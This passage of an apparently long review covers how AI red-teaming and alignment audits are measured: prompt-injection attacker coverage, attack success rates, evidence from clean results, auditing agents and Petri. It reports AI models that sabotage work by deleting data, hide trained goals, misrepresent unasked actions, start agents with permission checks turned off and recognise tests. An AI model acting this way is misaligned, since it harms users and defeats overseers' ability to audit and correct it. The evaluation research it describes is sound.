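| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 17, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last attacker scores higher than the second on both measures, although it found only half as many methods. The second attacker's three rare successes may be more useful than an even spread to a developer who wants to know every way into a system. Reports should therefore give the number of methods found alongside both measures.

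On AgentDyn, ASPIRE reported succeeding in 42.3% of tests with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the attacking model and 37.8% with the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash. But Flash-Lite caused a much narrower range of harm, which the success rate doesn't show. The consequences of its attacks had a normalised entropy of 0.593, against 0.903 for 3.7 Flash, and a Gini-Simpson index of 0.475, against 0.736.

Normalised entropy also depends on K, the number of categories the tester defines. The attacker with five vulnerabilities for each of four methods scores 1.00 if the tester defines only those four categories. If the tester uses a catalogue of 34 techniques, the same results score ln 4 / ln 34, or 0.39. The Gini-Simpson index is 0.75 in both cases, because empty categories add nothing to it.

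### What a catalogue can't count

Every coverage figure also depends on the catalogue used to measure it. AutoPI's sweep found a success for all six classes in PIAtlas, 31 of the 34 techniques and 78 of the 132 sub-techniques, so its coverage was 100%, 91% or 59%, depending on the level. If the designers add techniques to the catalogue, the percentages will change even though the attacks are the same.

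The denominator leaves out techniques that nobody has catalogued. AutoPI's attacking model writes from the catalogue's definitions, so it is unlikely to discover what is missing. Damianakis and Psounis call the completeness of their six classes a "falsifiable hypothesis, not a closed guarantee" and plan to update PIAtlas as new attacks appear. Even a class marked as covered could include new techniques that nobody has tried. For example, GPT-Red's fake chain of thought would probably count as structural spoofing, but a much cruder fake message would be enough to mark that class as covered.

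Another gap is that AutoPI specifies only one sub-technique at a time, while the typical hand-made injection in the public datasets uses three techniques from two classes. Trying every pair of sub-techniques would take 8,646 attempts per scenario, and trying every set of three would take 374,660.

Other attackers use different catalogues, so their coverage figures can't be compared with AutoPI's. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that targets personal assistants with long-term memory and instruction files. It crosses nine risks with twelve strategies, two stages of attack and five places where a planted instruction can persist, which gives 1,080 combinations. The software counts the tests collected for each combination and steers its generator towards those with few tests, because an unguided generator tends to repeat a few familiar pairings. The resulting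 benchmark includes every risk and every strategy, but its 330 cases can cover at most 31% of the combinations.

For *AutoPI*, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the techniques in each successful injection three times without being told which attacker had written it, and a technique normally counted if two of the three labels agreed. On a set of 64 texts, 89% of the sub-technique labels from a single pass matched a reference that one of the designers had helped to settle. A technique enters the count after one success, so one wrong label can add a technique that never worked.

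Rare techniques are the most exposed to this error, and AutoPI's lead depends on them. In the full results, its sweep covered 31 techniques and the best rival, the attacker from *Agent Against Agent*, covered 22. Random samples of 98 successes from each contained an average of 22.9 and 20.4 techniques. The lead was wider, 26.0 to 20.8, on scenarios that the stock injection had not broken. The designers also measured how much the attacks differed in meaning, which doesn't depend on the catalogue. Over all scenarios, the two attackers' attacks were about equally varied when measured with one language model, and the rival's were more varied when measured with another.

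The count doesn't distinguish untried techniques from failed ones. Fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeals never worked in AutoPI's sweep, but this doesn't show that Qwen3.6-35B resists them, because each worked for at least one of the three rival attackers. Every technique in the catalogue therefore succeeded against this target with at least one attacker.

AutoPI can miss a working technique because it stops at the first success in each scenario, so it tries the techniques late in its order in fewer scenarios. The attacking model may also fail to write the attack that the catalogue specifies. Only 73% of the sweep's successful lines showed the sub-technique they were meant to use. On the Gray Swan scenarios, the attacking model returned no usable line in 24% of the sweep's attempts because it declined some of the goals.

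The count also depends on both the attacker's range of techniques and the target's strength, so a tester who wants to argue that a target is secure has to publish which techniques were tried, how many times, and which failed. ASPIRE's map provides some of this information by separating confirmed, partial, failed and untested combinations. He et al. don't treat a failed test as proof of security.

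### Six scenarios against five

On Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust target in the study, AutoPI also reports a success rate 20% to 50% higher than those of the three rival attackers, and coverage of classes 25% to 400% higher. The counts behind these percentages are very small.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Maximum attempts per scenario | Classes that worked, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock injection | 4 of 97 | 1 | 3 |
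| *Agent Against Agent* | 5 of 97 | 50 to 200 | 2 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 5 of 97 | 100 | 4 |
| AutoDojo | 4 of 57 | 30 | 1 |
| AutoPI, sweep and revision | 6 of 97 | 529 | 5 |

The 20% difference is six scenarios against five, and the 50% difference is six against four on the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo, an attacker built for this benchmark, could run. AutoPI also had more than five times as many attempts per scenario as *Climbing the Hill*, and the designers did not equalise costs on Haiku as they had on Qwen.

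Four of AutoPI's six successes were in scenarios that the stock injection had already broken, so its own search added two. None of the other methods broke more than one scenario beyond the four that the stock injection broke. The coverage figures are also fragile, because AutoPI's five classes came from six successes.

AutoDojo's four successes all used the same text, which stated the attacker's goal without disguise. At least three were in scenarios where the stock injection had also succeeded. Haiku probably failed there more because of the tasks than because of any technique, yet the stock injection still gets credit for three classes in the coverage count. Running the plain request first in every scenario would show which successes needed a technique.

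## What an attack success rate or a clean result can show

AutoPI's success rate on Claude Haiku 5.5 can't be compared with its rivals' because their attempt budgets were too different, and testing many more scenarios would not have fixed that. In January 2026, researchers at Microsoft described when two success rates can be compared. In July, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs calculated how much a tester learns from a clean result, which is a campaign that found no failure.

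### When two success rates measure the same thing

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that nobody observes directly. A tester calculates the rate from particular attacks and goals, but the claim that one model is safer than another also covers attacks and goals outside the test.

A comparison of two rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Adding more patients would not fix that comparison. The second, measurement validity, requires that the test measure those probabilities accurately.

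To make clear which probability an attack success rate estimates, a tester has to state what counts as success, which goals the test represents, what the attacker knows and is allowed to do, and how the tester combines the results of individual attempts into a verdict on each goal. Published comparisons often differ on at least one of these.

Attacks being compared often get different numbers of attempts. An attack called Generation Exploitation sends plain harmful requests and varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. Its designers reported an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG, which searches for effective strings of characters. But Generation Exploitation sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings and kept the one that scored highest, while GCG got a single reply at the end of its search. With 392 replies, a request that works 1% of the time will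 work at least once in 98% of cases. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but those two figures don't establish that. A fairer test would also have tried 392 of the strings GCG produced during its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment with 49 replies per request under each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success rose steadily with temperature. The added randomness made many requests less likely to work, but it gave others that had almost no chance a slight one, which can be enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

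Elaborate jailbreaks can seem more effective than plain requests because of the same imbalance. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 tries per goal but sending the plain request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, at a very high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored less than 60%. The five-point gap means little because the two studies used different judges. Still, a new attack should outperform repeated plain requests before anyone calls it effective.

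Goals can also differ, or fail to represent what the tester says they do. Many of Chu and colleagues' 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activity and found that any answer to one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. Answering a harmless request still counts as a successful attack, so a model can get a high attack success rate just by being helpful. Mild requests can also distort comparisons between categories. If the requests about adult content are milder than those about crime, a model can seem weaker on adult content even when it isn't.

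The definition of success can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight attacks on three small models. One attack, which translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded in 96% of cases when success meant that the reply contained no stock refusal phrase, but in only 2.7% when a judge model had to find the answer specific and convincing. It ranked first among the eight attacks by the first definition and last by the second. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies merely translated the request back into English.

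Using the same test for both models does not guarantee a valid comparison. One may have been trained on the test's prompts, or the judge may make different errors on each model's replies. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models actually fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet it reports a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

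### From one attempt to a hundred

By the formula for independent attempts, an attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an ASR@100 of 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. This calculation also assumes that every goal is equally easy. Suppose a test has 100 goals and the average chance per attempt is 2%. That average can arise in very different ways:

| Chance of success per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@100 |
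|---|---|---|
| 2% for every goal | 2% | 87% |
| 10% for 20 goals, zero for the other 80 | 2% | 20% |
| 100% for 2 goals, zero for the other 98 | 2% | 2% |

A tester who tries each goal once can't tell these cases apart. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try each goal several times and use the results to estimate how the chances are spread. They describe that spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and predict the rate after N attempts from the rate after a smaller number, n:

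ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

When many goals have a near-zero chance of success per attempt, the exponent α is small and the success rate climbs slowly with more attempts. If ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.4, the formula predicts an ASR@1000 of 84%. If every goal had the same chance of success, the prediction would be almost 100%. In Feng and colleagues' tests, predictions from 100 attempts per goal differed from the measured ASR@1000 by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

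Because α differs between attacks, the attack that works better on the first try may not work better after more tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack called ADV-LLM had the higher success rate after one attempt, but the random alterations used in Best-of-N had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues produced a larger reversal by changing the budgets. On the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 replies per goal, while one that wraps the request in science fiction succeeded on 32% with one reply per goal. When each attack had at most five replies, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 percentage points lower than the fiction attack's. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

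Repeated attempts count as separate chances only if they can turn out differently. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which the target ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed and received the same text 100 times. Its replies could differ only through small irregularities in the computation, so the 100 attempts amounted to little more than one. Testers can detect this problem by counting the distinct replies.

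*The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the usual rule, which counts a goal as reached if any attempt succeeds, with a stricter one that some testers use, which requires every attempt to succeed. An attack that works 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but it has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten. The usual rule suits an intruder who needs to get in only once, while the stricter one is useful for judging whether an attack is dependable.

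The number of attempts can also decide whether a test finds anything. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 once each, none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times unchanged, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models, their judge model counted at least one success for 25 of the 50. The true number may be lower, because some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject and the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake. Even so, the model that got a clean result in the first test may well have answered some of the same requests if asked again.

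### How much evidence a clean result carries

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, weighs a clean result by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. If the ratio is 1, a clean result is equally likely either way, and the tester learns nothing from it. A ratio of one tenth divides the odds that the model is unsafe by ten. Kaur also expresses the evidence in bits, each of which halves those odds.

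Let p_u be the share of prompts on which an unsafe model does harm and p_s the share for an acceptable one. A model passes a single prompt with probability 1 minus its harm rate, so for n independent prompts without a failure the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

and the evidence in bits is −log₂ Λ. Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and an acceptable model that does harm half as often as an unsafe one. The last column below adds what happens to a tester who began by thinking the two equally likely.

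| Harm rate if unsafe | Harm rate if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Evidence | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 3.8 bits | 50% → 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 0.4 bits | 50% → 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | 0.04 bits | 50% → 49% |

In the first row, an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a run with no failures would be surprising. In the second row, an unsafe model would fail only about once in every two runs. It would complete a run without a failure 59% of the time, compared with 77% for the acceptable model.

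To shift the odds tenfold, a tester needs 458 clean prompts if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, 4,602 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 46,049 if it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical limit. If the harm rate in question is below about 1 in 70,000, a clean result on all 100,000 would not halve the odds. Kaur therefore wants developers to rely on other kinds of evidence for rare and catastrophic harms instead of building larger benchmarks.

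The 3.8 bits measure how strongly the clean run favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. If the tester would accept any rate up to 0.9%, the same run gives only about 0.8 bits in favour of 0.9% over 1%. A tester who prefers not to choose two rates can report an upper limit instead. With no failures in 520 independent prompts, the harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence.

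Kaur also finds that at a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean run carries more evidence than a run with one failure, 3.8 bits to 2.8. Both results favour the safer model, because the unsafe one would have failed about five times, so the comparison doesn't show that a clean run can cancel out a failure. At 1 in 1,000, a single failure points towards the unsafe model and carries more evidence than a clean run, 0.6 bits to 0.4.

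The formula holds only if the prompts are independent, and benchmarks contain many near-copies written from the same templates. Suppose the 520 prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 274 independent prompts. The evidence at a harm rate of 1 in 100 then drops from 3.8 bits to about 2.

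Developers also need to say what they counted. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five replies to each prompt. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful reply but not the share of replies that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

### Applying the formula to an attacker that adapts

An automated attacker doesn't send a fixed list of prompts, so Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the attacker's chances of success. Let q₁ be the chance that one campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. A clean campaign then carries

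−log₂ [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)] bits

| q₁ | q₀ | Evidence from one clean campaign | Acceptable models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 15% |
| 90% | 90% | None | 10% |

In the first row, a clean result is nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. In the last row, the attacker succeeds as often against acceptable models as against unsafe ones, so a clean result doesn't help to tell them apart. The success rate against unsafe models is the same in all three rows, so measuring that rate alone wouldn't distinguish between the rows.

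An acceptable model is one that rarely fails, so an attacker can still break it with enough tries. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 2% of tries and an acceptable one on 0.02%, and the tries are independent. With 100 tries, the attacker breaks the unsafe model 87% of the time and the acceptable one 2% of the time. With 10,000 tries, it breaks the unsafe model practically always and the acceptable one 86% of the time. A clean result after 10,000 tries is therefore much stronger evidence that a model is acceptable, but few acceptable models would produce one.

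Kaur's measure doesn't account for how likely the evidence is to occur. If an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unacceptable model and an 85% chance against an acceptable one, five clean campaigns provide 2.92 bits of evidence by this measure. But an acceptable model would survive all five less than once in 10,000 times, so a tester could hardly plan on that result. If the attacker's chance against an acceptable model were 10% instead, that model would survive all five 59% of the time.

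The independence assumption also needs more care here than with a benchmark, because each of an adaptive attacker's tries builds on the last. Kaur counts the attacker's whole campaign as one trial, and a second trial has to start over with a new seed or operator. GPT-Red's three runs through OpenAI's ten coding-agent scenarios are therefore three trials, not thirty.

Fresh starts don't remove a blind spot that every run shares. Suppose an attacker always finds one half of all possible faults and never finds the other. Its q₁ is 50%, and if it raises no false alarms, one clean campaign provides one bit of evidence. Nine more clean campaigns add nothing, because the first has already ruled out every fault this attacker can find, yet the formula would credit the ten campaigns with ten bits. As with ASR@k, multiplying an average chance over many runs exaggerates the result because it ignores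 differences between cases. The loss of variety that Tava measured in trained attackers makes this a practical concern.

The most serious gap is that testers rarely know q₁ or q₀. Kaur chose 90% and 10% to illustrate the formula and says they are not estimates for any published attacker. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks succeed up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. But those rates can't serve as q₁ and q₀, because being newer does not establish that a model is safe.

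To estimate q₁, a tester needs what Kaur calls a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Estimating q₀ is harder because it takes a model known to be acceptable. But q₁ alone limits how much a clean campaign can show. Since q₀ can't be less than zero, a clean campaign provides at most −log₂(1 − q₁) bits. If an attacker finds the fault half the time, a clean result provides at most one bit, however few false alarms the attacker raises. The true figure will be lower if the model under test behaves better when it notices the test than the positive control did.

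### Measuring attackers on planted faults

Researchers can make a positive control by training a fault into a model on purpose, and then have an attacker look for it without being told what it is. People have also done this as investigators, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains that it gave no detection rate because it had only ten prepared models and one team, who could not start again once they knew the answers. Researchers can rerun an AI agent from scratch as often as they like.

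Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three such agents. One had to uncover a goal that a model had been trained to hide. It succeeded in 13% of runs, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Those rates may be too high, because Anthropic also used the same model while developing the agent. By the formula above, failing to find such a goal gives at most 0.2 bits of evidence that the model doesn't have one for a single agent, and 0.8 bits for the group. Another agent, built for broad searches, turned up seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read through its many suspicious conversations to find them.

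In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment of this kind. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses, and a classifier checked whether any described the hidden behaviour. The last column below treats a run that missed the behaviour as a clean result for that behaviour.

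| Models and tools | Behaviour found | Most that a miss can show |
|---|---|---|
| All models, ordinary chat only | 35.5% | 0.63 bits |
| All models, best extra tool | 58.0% | 1.25 bits |
| Easiest type of model, average over tools | 51.3% | 1.04 bits |
| Hardest type of model, average over tools | 22.2% | 0.36 bits |

The easiest and hardest types of model had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest had learned them from documents describing the behaviour, and the hardest from sample conversations, followed by stronger training against confessing. An attacker's measured power therefore depends heavily on how the researchers planted the fault, and nobody knows which method produces faults most like those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that accidental faults are harder to find, because the narrow training used to plant faults leaves traces inside a model.

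Averages over many behaviours also hide large differences. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in 15 of 16 with a tool that sent the model many varied texts to continue. At those rates, a miss could provide 0.09 bits of evidence that the behaviour is absent in the first case and 4 bits in the second. A developer worried about a particular fault should therefore measure the attacker on that fault, with the tools it will use in the real test.

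*AuditBench* gives only half of what Kaur's formula needs. Its agent makes ten guesses about every model it investigates, but Sheshadri and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for models without a planted behaviour.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, did include unaltered models. Their agent writes scenarios meant to draw out a given behaviour, plays the user's part and has a judge score the target's conduct. They used written instructions to give Claude models ten different quirks, then held 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its ordinary counterpart. In nine of the ten cases, the altered model showed the quirk clearly more often. The exception was self-promotion, which the agent drew out of both models at similarly high rates, so its success did not show which model had been given the quirk.

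Gupta and colleagues measured rates per conversation, not per campaign. A model instructed to behave oddly may also be easier to detect than one trained to do so. Their results depended on the agent's underlying model. For a quirk that made the target increasingly enthusiastic, the agent measured a gap between the altered and ordinary targets of only about one point out of ten when it ran on GPT-5, compared with about six when it ran on other models.

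Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, came closest to measuring both chances for a whole campaign. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to sort them.

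The researcher classified all five models correctly, whereas the automated auditor's own summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was hard to find among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misconduct. This was partly because experimental training had left the benign models worse behaved than Anthropic's released models. All three saboteurs' scores would have stood out against those of the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result therefore depends as much on which "safe" model is used for comparison as on which fault is planted.

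Even the perfect score is weak evidence about q₁ and q₀. Finding three saboteurs out of three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a q₁ as low as 37%, and raising no false alarm on two benign models is compatible with a q₀ as high as 78%. An auditor would have to catch 14 faulty models out of 14 to show that q₁ is at least 80%. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide, so the result is little evidence of whether an auditor would catch a model that did.

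None of these experiments tells a developer how likely an attacker is to report a fault in a new model if the model is faulty, or if it is sound. But they show how researchers could estimate both chances by planting many faults with several methods, mixing in a similar number of sound models, not telling the attacker which models are faulty, and publishing the results for each kind of fault.

### Whether a fault exists and how often it occurs

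A single confirmed failure shows that a model can fail in that way. In Kaur's calculation, reproducing a harmful reply multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 20 if the chance of a false alarm is 5%. A clean result barely changes those odds if the failure is rare. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of faults from their criticism, because it doesn't involve comparing rates.

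But as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes, finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how frequently the failure happens. That also depends on how often people send such inputs:

rate in use = sum over all kinds of input of (share of use × chance of failure)

Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that makes a model fail 80% of the time, and one conversation in ten million contains something like it. The model then fails this way in about 8 of every 100 million conversations. If someone posts the prompt online and something like it now appears in one conversation in 10,000, the failure occurs once in every 12,500 conversations, even though the model hasn't changed. The attacker's 80% is a poor guide to either rate, and an estimate from past use would also have missed the increase.

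Ordinary benchmarks don't supply the shares. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. A clean result on the benchmarks therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in everyday use without a further assumption. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison can't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

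Other researchers try to estimate the failure rate in use directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes tests that place a model in conversations like those it will have after release, but simple sampling is too coarse for very rare failures. The paper's own method estimates how likely a given level of bad behaviour is for a stated population of prompts. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes failures more common, then works back to the original rate. In one comparison, it needed 4,096 runs, while direct sampling needed about 87 times as many.

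Methods like these could let tests detect lower harm rates, because Kaur's limit applies to independent draws at the model's normal rate. Kaur calls it an open question whether adaptive testing can avoid needing ten times as many trials for a failure that is ten times rarer. An 87-fold reduction in one comparison doesn't answer it, since the amount of testing needed may start lower but still grow just as fast. The estimates also hold only for the population of prompts behind them, and an adversary can send prompts from outside it.

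## Petri: auditing agents and targets that notice the test

The saboteurs trained by Treutlein and colleagues deleted data and broke code without being attacked. To find faults like these, an auditing agent sets up a situation in which the target could lie, cheat or do damage, and watches what the target does. It doesn't have to plant instructions or talk the target out of a refusal.

Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, is an auditing agent that Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. Some of its tests, like ordinary red teaming, check whether the target will help with a harmful request. Others look for behavior that no user asked for, such as deceiving the user or resisting shutdown.

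### From a seed instruction to a score

In an early study with Petri, Anthropic examined when a model will report its employer's wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. A researcher starts such a test by writing a seed instruction, which describes the scene and the behaviour of interest in ordinary language. The target was an agent at a fictional company. It had a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and there was evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files.

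The auditor, a language model, turns the seed into a plan. It writes the system message that gives the target its job, defines tools for reading files or sending email, and plays the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result, such as the documents in a folder the target opens or the confirmation that its email to a regulator was sent.

The auditor plans each step based on what the target has just done. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, or write the first words of the target's reply and let the target continue. When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript on set dimensions, such as deception, sycophancy (too much flattery or agreement) and how concerning the behaviour was overall. Petri runs many seeds in parallel, and the researcher uses the scores to decide which transcripts to read.

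A researcher can test a new idea this way in minutes, because nobody has to build the fictional company by hand. But the judge can make the same kinds of mistakes as the judge in the Llama Scout test, and no simple program can check its verdict on whether a reply was deceptive.

### What the first study found

Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. On the overall score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.15, very slightly better than GPT-5. GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and two Gemini 2.5 models scored between 0.42 and 0.44.

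Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the absolute scores depend on how many of the seeds give the target a chance to misbehave, and that this number is largely arbitrary. A score of 0.15 therefore doesn't mean that the model misbehaved 15% of the time. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models on the same seeds. Even then, Sonnet 4.5's narrow lead deserves some caution, since Anthropic built both the test and the winner. Anthropic itself gave another reason for caution, Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it was in a test.

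The whistleblowing scenes show why the scores need interpretation. Several models tried to report their fictional employers, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at about 0.8. When the researchers changed one feature of the scene at a time, models reported much less often if the system message gave them less freedom to act, and somewhat less often if the company's leaders were not involved. But some still tried to report a company whose "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that these models were partly following the pattern of a familiar story, though a reader who had only the scores might have concluded that they were trying to prevent harm.

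People who read the transcripts also corrected a misleading sign of improvement in the second version of Petri, which Anthropic released in January 2026. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the researchers made the scenes more realistic, but some targets had simply missed the opportunity for misconduct, which the new scenes introduced later and surrounded with mundane material. Reading the transcripts also helped people explain Grok 4's high score for deceiving users. It often did something unasked and then misrepresented it when the user asked about it.

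The second version has 181 seeds. For each target, Anthropic ran every seed once with each of two auditors and had three judges score each of the 362 resulting transcripts. Using several auditors and judges makes the averages less dependent on one model's tendencies. But with one run per seed and auditor, the results are weak evidence of how a target would usually behave in any particular scene.

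### Audits in reports on new models

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the results now appear near the front of its safety reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls the model "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports slightly worse results than Opus 5's and better results than Mythos 5's. It also has a section on the audit's potential blind spots.

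The audit is only part of the case Anthropic makes for a model. Anthropic reported a better audit result for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, but in the same report it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Monitoring of internal use had also caught Mythos 5.1 starting other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases were very rare and happened while the model was trying to finish a user's task. An auditor would probably not find this behavior unless someone had written a seed for it.

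Other organisations use auditing agents too. OpenAI lists them among its checks on model behaviour, along with fixed tests and monitoring during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe simulated scenes where the target, a research assistant inside a leading AI company, has chances to undermine safety research. They tested four models and examined how well the models could tell such scenes from real use.

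In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company would see Petri's results as neutral. The handover does not address the problem of targets recognising the test.

### Measuring whether a target suspects a test

The simplest way to measure how often a target notices the test is to count the transcripts in which it writes, in its reasoning or its reply, that it may be in one. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

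A model that raises the possibility of being tested may not believe it, and it might also raise it in real conversations. Suppose a model does this in 96% of tests and 80% of real conversations. Its suspicion would be only 1.2 times as common in tests, so it would hardly help the model tell the two apart. If the model raised the possibility in 5% of real conversations, the suspicion would be about 19 times as common in tests. A figure for tests alone therefore shows how often the model raises the possibility, but not how well it can recognise a test.

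Checking only for written suspicion can also miss a lot, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Researchers therefore look for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's estimate that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main audit. This happened most in scenes about shutdown, high autonomy and the discovery of unethical conduct. The average understates the problem because developers most need to know how the model would really behave in those scenes.

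Anthropic has since used a stricter measure. An investigating model with tools for reading internal activity examines each audit transcript, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice the target made. The blogger cheema compares the results for recent models in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

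| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Target privately considered that it was in a test | About 29% of transcripts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal awareness connected to a choice | 32% of transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal awareness connected to a choice | 35% of transcripts |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal awareness connected to a choice | 36% of transcripts |
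| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal awareness connected to a choice | 43% of transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Target considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% of cases (UK AISI) |

The two figures for Mythos 5.2 are compatible, because a model can think about a test far more often than this affects its behavior. They also come from different scenes and different versions of the model. The rise from 32% to 43% is easier to interpret because the measure stayed the same, but it could also reflect a stronger investigating model finding more evidence.

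Another method tests directly whether the target can tell an audit from real use. Researchers show it a transcript of each, side by side, and ask which is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, and a rate of 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. Because the target is asked to look for differences, it may notice more in this test than it would during a task.

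### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

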